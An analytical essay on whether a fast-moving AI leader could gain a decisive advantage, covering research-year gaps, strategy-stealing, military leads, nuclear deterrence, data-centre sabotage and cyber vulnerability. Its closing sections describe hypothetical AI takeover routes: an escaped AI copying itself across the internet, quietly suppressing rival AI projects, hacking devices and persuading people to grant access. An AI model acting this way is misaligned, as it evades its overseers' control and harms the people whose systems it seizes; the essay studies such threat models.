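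A serious AI project can afford the 64 chips needed to run one copy of a model, but it would need many copies to match a research staff. Peter Wildeford, also quoted by thezvi, guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their own models as members of the public do. The figure is rough, but a gap that large explains why two groups with the same model can have very different speedups.

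Suppose a leader does research at 30 times human speed (*L*), and a rival has the same model but a tenth of the chips. If progress is proportional to chips, the rival's speed (*F*) is 3 times human speed. If larger projects waste some of their chips on duplicated work, so that a tenth of the chips does about a third of the useful research, the rival's speed is 10 times human speed. The capability gap is *L* × *d*/*F*, where *d* is the original head start, so the head start grows tenfold in the first case and threefold in the second, even though both projects run the same model.

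Income determines who can buy more chips, and closed developers collect most of it. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, were open. But closed providers received 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure cited by Tom's Hardware. That share may have fallen since, and many large customers don't buy through OpenRouter. Still, a popular model sold at a low price brings in much less money for chips than a less popular one sold at a high price.

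### From months to research-years

To turn a lag in months into a capability gap, we need to know how much research the leader did in those months. thezvi writes that Chinese developers are fewer months behind than they used to be, but "the months are denser now". If Anthropic's old pace counts as 1, the gap in research-years is the lag in years multiplied by *L*, the leader's present pace. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on 3 December was 93 days, so the gap was 93/365 × 1.9, or 0.48 research-years.

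The table uses METR's central estimate and the two values that would not have surprised METR. The one-month lag between the top companies is an assumption based on how often a different company takes first place.

| Lag behind the public leader | *L* = 1.3 | *L* = 1.9 | *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (another top company) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 93 days (best Chinese open model) | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
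| 4 months (open models, Epoch AI's general index) | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 175 days (best American open model) | 0.62 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| 6.5 months (open models, cybersecurity) | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The last row assumes that cybersecurity ability grows at the same rate as general ability, which may be wrong. Researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so the old pace was faster than that of unaided humans. All the gaps would be somewhat larger if measured in years of unaided human research.

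Tomasik's claim depends less on the size of today's gap than on whether the follower is speeding up too. Suppose that in late 2025 the best open developer was 0.3 research-years behind, roughly the three and a half months that yaroslavvb's comparison gives at the old pace. If it had kept to that pace for a year while Anthropic worked 1.9 times as fast, the gap would have grown to 1.2 research-years, and the open developer would now be more than seven calendar months behind. On the public index it is three months behind, so it must have nearly matched Anthropic's acceleration, with an *F* close to 1.9.

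This is the best evidence for the companion claim, but it is weaker than it looks. If private tests are a better guide and the true lag is five and a half months, the gap is 0.87 research-years. For the gap to have grown to that from 0.3, the follower's pace would have to have been about 1.3, so it would have shared only a third of the leader's acceleration. Its pace would be higher if private tests would also have shown a longer lag a year earlier. A hidden lead of three months would add another 0.48 research-years, minus whatever the follower was holding back.

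Other uncertainties could make the gap smaller. If METR has overestimated Anthropic's acceleration, each month of lag contains less research. The open-weight lags also overstate the leader's lead over its closest competitors, because OpenAI and Google are closer to it than Moonshot is. But all these figures already include the benefits of distillation and published research, so they understate how much a follower depends on the leader's willingness to sell. If Anthropic stopped selling its best models, Moonshot's *F* might fall even if its own researchers worked as fast as before.

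Even if only the leader had had the 2026 speedup, it would not have pulled very far ahead. If the leader's speed *L* is 1.9 and the follower's speed *F* stays at 1, a gap of 0.48 research-years grows to 0.92 by the time the follower reaches the leader's old position. The ratio *L*/*F* can't exceed 1.9 unless the follower slows down. So the evidence so far is that rivals can roughly keep up with a doubling of speed, which is much easier than keeping up with the thousandfold speedup in Tomasik's argument.

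The same head start would matter far more if the leader reached 30 times human speed. A follower also running at 30 times human speed would still be 0.48 research-years behind, and would need six days to do that much research. A follower still at 1.9 times human speed, with the models and chips of late 2026, would need three months, and the leader would do 7.6 years of research in that time.

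## When a gap in capability becomes a decisive advantage over others who are also fast

According to P3, speed lets one project take over only if others lack it. But rivals who are just as fast may still be behind in capability. Tomasik's answer works only if their speed helps them resist and the leader's remaining lead is too small for it to dominate them.

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has written a book on machine ethics, gives a reason to think that no lead would be big enough. Tomasik, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, reports Hall's argument that an AI trying to improve itself into a world superpower would have to outpace the entire world economy, which at the time meant seven billion people plus all their machines and natural resources, and that it would do better to specialise and sell its services. Tomasik adds that people who want power usually go into finance,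 lobbying or technology, and he asks why an AI would instead plot world domination in isolation.

Hall applied the same reasoning to hardware in "Engineering Utopia", a workshop paper for the 2008 AGI conference. He argued that an AI that is good at writing software should keep doing that and buy its chips from Intel. The AI might get better at making chips, but so will Intel. Tyler quotes this passage in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* and finds it unconvincing, although he doubts that takeoff will be sudden. He argues that a very capable AI might earn so much that a small fraction of its income would pay for an enormous research budget. If regulators kept it from sharing technology with Intel, it might find Intel too slow, design its own chips and overtake the company.

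Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, thinks an AI could improve itself without limit, because the scientific community seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn even though every individual scientist does. He concludes that anyone who can build a human-level machine can build one that emulates the whole community. He also expects that, ten years after the first such machine, hardware of the same price would run it a thousand times as fast as a person, and it could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. On those figures, a rich project could have its own scientific community, but it would still lack the world's mines, factories and farms.

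The faster the world grows, the harder it is to outpace. Suppose a company produces a thousandth of world output and doubles its production every year. If the rest of the world doubles its output every twenty-five years, the company overtakes it in a little over ten years. If the rest of the world also doubles its output every year, the company's share stays at a thousandth. Hall's argument is therefore strongest in the society P4 describes, where everyone else is accelerating too.

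It is much weaker against a project that takes what it wants, because such a project doesn't need to outproduce its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Cortés landed with a few hundred men and almost no economy of his own, and he won without outproducing the Aztecs. Technology alone didn't decide the outcome, though, because he was also helped by smallpox and by tens of thousands of local allies who hated the Aztecs.

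### Copying the leader's strategy

Christiano has a more general argument that comparable rivals should be able to keep their relative position, and it covers force as well as trade. He calls it the *strategy-stealing assumption*, after a proof about board games. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too.

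Christiano supposes that AIs with goals hostile to ours control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. Whatever the hostile AIs do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with equally good AI can do as well. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, had argued for this by symmetry. She imagined the people divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the hostile AIs and each copying what those AIs do. All hundred groups would then be in the same position, so each could expect a hundredth of the influence, and people could expect to keep their 99 per cent.

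If the same holds among AI projects, five equal projects that are all fast should each keep about a fifth. A leader with 30 per cent of the resources should keep about 30 per cent. P3 requires almost exactly this, but it holds only if the others have comparable AI. Christiano calls it an assumption because he can think of many ways it might fail.

*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* sorts his reasons into groups. Several of them concern goals that make influence easier to gain. Training an AI to pursue a goal, or building an institution around it, is easier when someone can check the results. It is easy to check whether an AI has increased a bank balance, but not whether it has helped people live well. Simple goals are also easier for allies to agree on. Some values require living humans to decide eventually what the resources are for, so whoever holds those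 values has to work to keep humans alive and protect them from manipulation. An AI whose only goal is to fill space with copies of itself does not have to do this.

Taylor's argument also requires a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is always another's gain. Threats break that condition. A player who can destroy things everyone values, and who minds the destruction less than the others, can demand more than its share. The others can copy the threat, but that doesn't help if they would never carry it out.

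Wei Dai raised another problem in a discussion with Christiano. People make mistakes about what they want and can't follow very complex plans, so an AI that defers to its user may be unable to copy a subtle strategy that a rival AI has adopted. Christiano replied that the user would leave the method to the AI. The user would ask it to gain money and influence that the user could later use for any purpose, rather than give it a narrow order such as to start a car company. He was more worried that people would hand resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

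Many of these asymmetries matter less when companies with ordinary commercial goals compete. They matter more again if one company lets its AI act freely while the others insist on understanding each step, as some cautious software firms do with code.

Copying also takes time. Rivals could copy a plan to get rich over twenty years, but not a surprise attack that has already disabled their computers. A fast leader might make many moves before anyone responds, unlike a player in a board game, who has to take turns. The assumption is therefore reasonable for strategies that take longer to succeed than rivals take to notice and copy them. If everyone is fast, rivals notice and copy sooner, which supports Tomasik's argument, but an attack also succeeds sooner.

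### Whether a lead of months is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, that a surprisingly short lead could be decisive. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

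Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20- or 30-year lead that the coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. But a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years, too little to expect the American army of 1991 to have destroyed the American army of 1988 in a hundred hours.

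So the Gulf War doesn't support his claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He argues instead that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. The first superhuman systems might then win before anyone had time to build a new army, by hacking older militaries to shut them down, using small swarms of drones to threaten every enemy leader and their families, or spreading engineered diseases.

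Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine" and set it out in three steps. First, an AI that automates AI research gives its owner a lead that can only grow. Second, the owner uses that lead to develop new weapons and defences. Third, it uses or threatens to use them to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its position permanent. The first step assumes that the follower is not similarly fast and gains little from spillover.

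In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the leader's weapons would work against someone only slightly less advanced. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) Progress may be too smooth for any single step in capability to let an AI overpower everyone below it, including those just one step behind. People who expect the winner to dominate seem to imagine that such a step exists. If capability were numbered by level, an AI at level 30 might easily defeat rivals at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over rivals at level 29.

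The right comparison for P3 is with opponents who are also fast. Aschenbrenner's examples pit superintelligence against "pre-superintelligence" militaries, which lack that speed. A hacker that could disable any military computer of 2024 might achieve very little against networks that an AI from three months earlier had spent those months repairing.

Small leads can be decisive in some contests. In high-frequency trading, a trader who is ahead by a few millionths of a second takes the whole profit. Computer security is somewhat similar, since an attacker who finds one way in may get everything. A small lead is usually not decisive in a war between armies. If hacking alone could win a war, months might be enough even against a rival one step behind, but if the leader also has to build things, the rival has time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the political scientists Jeffrey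 Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt on historical grounds that an advance in AI would quickly produce military dominance. On this view, military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and robotics has so far not been able to produce them quickly.

For the same reason, the gaps in research-years calculated for 2026 shouldn't be read as military leads. A follower's submarines are no worse after it falls 7.6 research-years behind in AI. The leader still has to design, test and manufacture better weapons, and each stage takes calendar time.

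A follower can also steal the leader's model. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a widely used scale of security runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means a developer can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states. AI companies were generally thought to be at 2 or 3 in 2025, and could not reach 4 within a few months. Aschenbrenner is, if anything, more alarmed. He thinks the lead would be decisive but that the United States is on course to lose it. In his view, China could easily infiltrate American laboratories, steal the essential algorithms or the model itself, and then run more chips than the United States because it can build power stations quickly.

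An intelligence explosion might widen the gap too quickly for any of this to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive advantage requires somebody to keep control of the leading AI, which is harder when development is very fast and careless. This is a good reason to doubt that the leading company or country would end up dominant, but an AI that escaped its owner's control could still dominate the leader's rivals.

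### What race models assume

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of a race between two countries to develop very powerful AI. Each modeller has to choose in advance what the loser gets, so these models can show how countries ought to behave if winning is decisive, but not whether it is.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets the second mover's payoff at about zero. The winner takes everything, and the loser gives up its sovereignty. Tan then adds a risk that the AI escapes control and ruins both countries. Making this catastrophe larger does not deter either country in the model, because a country suffers it whether it or its rival causes it.

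In a simplified example with invented numbers, winning is worth 100, deployment carries a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000, and a country loses 40 by rushing to deploy first. If my rival is about to deploy, I can wait or deploy first.

- Waiting gives me 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200.
- Deploying first gives me 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 40 = −160.

I deploy, although both of us would be far better off if nobody did. Raising the loss from the catastrophe to 10,000 lowers both results by 1,800 and leaves the difference at 40. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the set of conditions in which countries deploy at an expected loss, and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

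If coming second is worth 60 instead of nothing, perhaps because the technology spreads, waiting gives me 0.8 × 60 − 200 = −152. That beats −160, so I wait. With these numbers, the race ends as soon as second place is worth more than 50. Tan also finds that sharing enough of the prize would remove the incentive to rush. The alarming result therefore depends on the near-zero payoff for second place. Tan justifies that payoff by claiming that the first AGI will let its owner dominate every field, which already assumes that a lead is decisive.

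*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the winner's advantage ranges from 0, where it makes no difference who wins, to 1, where the winner takes all. The model also includes how far ahead one country is, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. Each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, a catastrophe doesn't have to be as bad for a mutual pause to be stable. Roussel and colleagues don't estimate the true size of the advantage, but they say it depends on, among other things, how hostile the countries are, how much the loser gains from spillover and how quickly a win in AI turns into military strength.

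Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the question into a simple table of payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters. They first lower the payoffs when both countries race, because of the danger, and then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance. The table shows one country's payoffs before and after these changes.

| This country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
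|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking, they are right, because racing is now only as good as holding back when the rival holds back. But racing is still better when the rival races, so a cautious country that knew nothing about its rival would race. That would change only if the payoff for winning alone fell below 3. This would require a firmer belief that a small lead isn't decisive than they claim to have, since they describe their doubts as inconclusive.

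### Nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons is the hardest rival to dominate because it only needs enough of them to survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker's cities in return, so it keeps some on submarines and mobile launchers. A realistic model can't give a value of zero to a second mover with a secure nuclear force, however far behind its AI is.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome this too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the enemy's bases and sabotage its weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 as evidence that good defences work, since Israel and its allies shot down a reported 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles.

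Intercepting 99 per cent of nuclear warheads is far from enough. If a country fired 1,500 warheads, 15 would get through. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of them, the defender would need to intercept each one with a reliability of 99.993 per cent. The odds improve if the defending country strikes first and destroys most of the warheads on the ground and at sea. If a surprise attack eliminated 99 per cent of them and the defences had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of the remaining 15, there would be about a 14 per cent chance that at least one got through.

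Even that calculation overstates the attacker's chances, because it treats each warhead as an independent risk. One submarine carries dozens of warheads, and if the new sensors fail to detect a certain type of submarine, they will probably miss every submarine of that type. The attacker would have to risk its cities on a system that nobody had ever used in a real war.

The defender benefits here from being fast too. A country whose AI is only one step behind could use it to look for ways of hiding its submarines from the new sensors, to search its bases for drones and to protect the communications that would carry a retaliatory order. It only needs to leave the leader unsure whether it could prevent retaliation, which doesn't require matching the leader's technology in general. But it can't build new submarines at digital speed, so if the leader finds a way to track the existing fleet, an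 equally clever rival might understand the problem and still be unable to solve it in time.

Uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can also be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a nuclear power might have good reason to keep its missiles ready to launch at the first ambiguous warning if it merely believed that a rival could find its weapons. Autonomous weapons could add to the danger by attacking command centres very quickly, and AI could speed up military decisions so much that no one has time to call the other side. An attempt to gain a decisive advantage could therefore lead to a war that gives no one such an advantage.

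Nuclear deterrence also protects against only some kinds of takeover. No government could credibly threaten to destroy a city because a foreign company was gaining market share. Tomasik suggests that a country with superintelligence might outcompete the rest of the world economically, which would make military power unnecessary. He also thinks AI would allow much closer surveillance and control than the United States could have exercised in the 1940s, so a monopoly might last without anyone dropping a bomb. AI companies have no nuclear weapons, so if the leader's rivals are other companies, deterrence protects them only as far as their governments would treat an attack on a company as an attack on the country.

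### Threatening the leader's computers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence for AI that they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, on the model of mutual assured destruction. Any country that seemed close to building a superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project, by secret sabotage if possible, by open cyberattack if necessary, and by bombing the data centres as a last resort. Knowing this, no country would try. They argue that sabotage would cost much less than trying to win the race and would be less likely to fail.

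If they are right, a follower can catch up by holding the leader back as well as by advancing its own research. How much this helps depends on the follower's speed. With the gap of 0.48 research-years estimated for the best Chinese open model, a follower at 1.9 times human speed would have to keep the leader idle for three months to catch up, but one at thirty times human speed would need only six days. At that speed, a brief power failure could change who is ahead, so a small lead between fast projects is a very insecure basis for domination.

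However, the leader's speed gives rivals less time to decide on sabotage. While a rival government spends a month finding out what is happening in a data centre and deciding whether to attack it, a leader running at thirty times human speed does two and a half years of research. Some of that research might go into protecting the data centre.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence of this kind to an unrestricted race in some circumstances, but they doubt it would last. Sabotage can stop a large cluster of chips, but not the steady improvement of algorithms and hardware elsewhere. Eventually a project might need so few chips that its rivals couldn't find them. Cyberattacks have also done less targeted damage than people expected, even in wars between countries that are good at them. If AI companies used their own models to fix flaws in their systems, missiles might be the only threat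 left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced model there.

The threat also works only if everyone believes it. A country that doesn't think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage won't expect anyone to go to war over it, and may carry on until it is bombed. So if a government believes a small lead would be decisive, it could act to stop a rival from ever using one.

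### What a digital society exposes

P4 has a drawback that Tomasik doesn't weigh against its benefits. The more of society runs on computers, the more an attacker can seize by breaking into them. Someone who controlled every computer in 1950 would have controlled very little, but in a society digital enough to keep up with the leading AI project, the same person would control the factories, banks, laboratories and perhaps the army.

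The same conditions that make such a society useful to the leader's rivals also make it vulnerable. Work that runs at machine speed can do serious damage before anyone notices a problem. If decisions don't wait for a human, no human can refuse an intruder's orders. A ministry staffed by human clerks is slower, but an intruder can't take it over just by guessing a password.

Shared software makes it easier for a leader to overcome all its rivals at once. Suppose a leader has ten rivals and an even chance of finding a way into any given piece of software. Its chance of getting into all ten rivals' systems is about one in a thousand if they each use different software, but one in two if they all use the same software. Ten rivals who all adopt the best tools available, as P4 more or less requires, may therefore be no more of an obstacle to a takeover than one rival would be.

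But a single update to shared software can also protect everyone who installs it, and defenders who own the software can search it for flaws before an attacker does. Tyler points out that criminals have been hijacking networks of other people's computers for years to send spam and attack companies. The easiest targets may therefore be gone, or better defended, by the time the first superintelligence arrives.

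The outcome depends partly on whether people can fix software flaws as fast as AI finds them. AI might find a flaw without any help, while the repair waits until a volunteer has time. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in widely used software and the software's maintainers can repair 200. After a year, 9,600 flaws are still unfixed, and anyone with an equally good AI can find them too.

A backlog like this needn't cause security to collapse, because attackers may exploit only a small share of the flaws that exist. But if the number of flaws doubles and that share stays the same, attackers will exploit twice as many. The share also reflects the habits of criminals and spies who want money or secrets. A project trying to disable all its rivals at once would choose flaws differently, and might save the best ones until it needed them.

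Cryptography is the extreme case of shared software, because banks, governments and software companies all rely on a few standard methods to keep messages secret and to prove where an update came from. Suppose the models of two rival AI companies both found weaknesses in these methods, and the companies shared the details only with their government.

Such a case would give Tomasik some support, because two rivals would both have a highly sensitive capability. If each knew that the other could do this kind of work, both would have strong reason to check their own defences, even if they had found different weaknesses, and neither could count on surprising the other.

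Only the two companies and one government would know the details, and everyone else would have to trust them. If two projects have a sensitive capability, neither can easily use it to dominate the other, but that might matter little to a third country. Secrecy might still be the right choice, because publishing a weakness before anyone can repair it helps attackers most. Responsible behaviour by the leaders can therefore widen the gap between them and their followers.

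Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the balance between attack and defence in computer security as unknown, and note that it matters most when both sides have similar resources, which describes the rivals in P3 well. If defence has the advantage, shared speed protects them. If attack has the advantage, each of several fast projects could disable the others, and whichever struck first might win with hardly any lead.

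### Takeover without an explosion

Tomasik goes beyond the speed argument in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay and concedes that an AI might be an exception to Hall's conclusion that it would do better to earn its living. It might think of a plan for world domination that no human has thought of. Tomasik doubts this, though he allows that a very alien mind might surprise us. He takes seriously a second possibility, that the AI might copy itself across the internet, since it is software. Even an AI no cleverer than a person might gain control of human infrastructure this way and so take over the world. He adds that "No 'foom' is required", where "foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion.

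He imagines it happening partly through trade. A good way for an AI to spread is to become a product that many people want to install, so Hall may be right about how it would begin. Once it was widely installed, the AI could quietly suppress competing AI projects, break into computers and household devices, or persuade people to give it access to sensitive systems. It could do this by being present in many places and coordinating its actions across them, even if it were no faster or smarter than anyone else.

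This kind of takeover would be harder with the best models of 2026, because each copy needs at least a rack of expensive chips. An escaped AI couldn't hide on people's laptops. It would have to run in data centres, whose owners watch their electricity bills and might notice. But efficient software would need fewer of these machines, and a more digital society would have far more of them, so P4 makes the takeover easier by increasing the supply of hardware.

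A digital society also supplies other AIs, which might be able to stop the escaped one. If they are as capable as it is and control more of the world's computers, the strategy-stealing argument is a reason to expect them to win. This assumes that they oppose it. If most companies and governments use the same few models, the AIs guarding the computers may be copies of the one attacking them, with the same weaknesses and perhaps the same aims. Many organisations might then have the speed, as P4 requires, but there might be few independent parties to resist a takeover.
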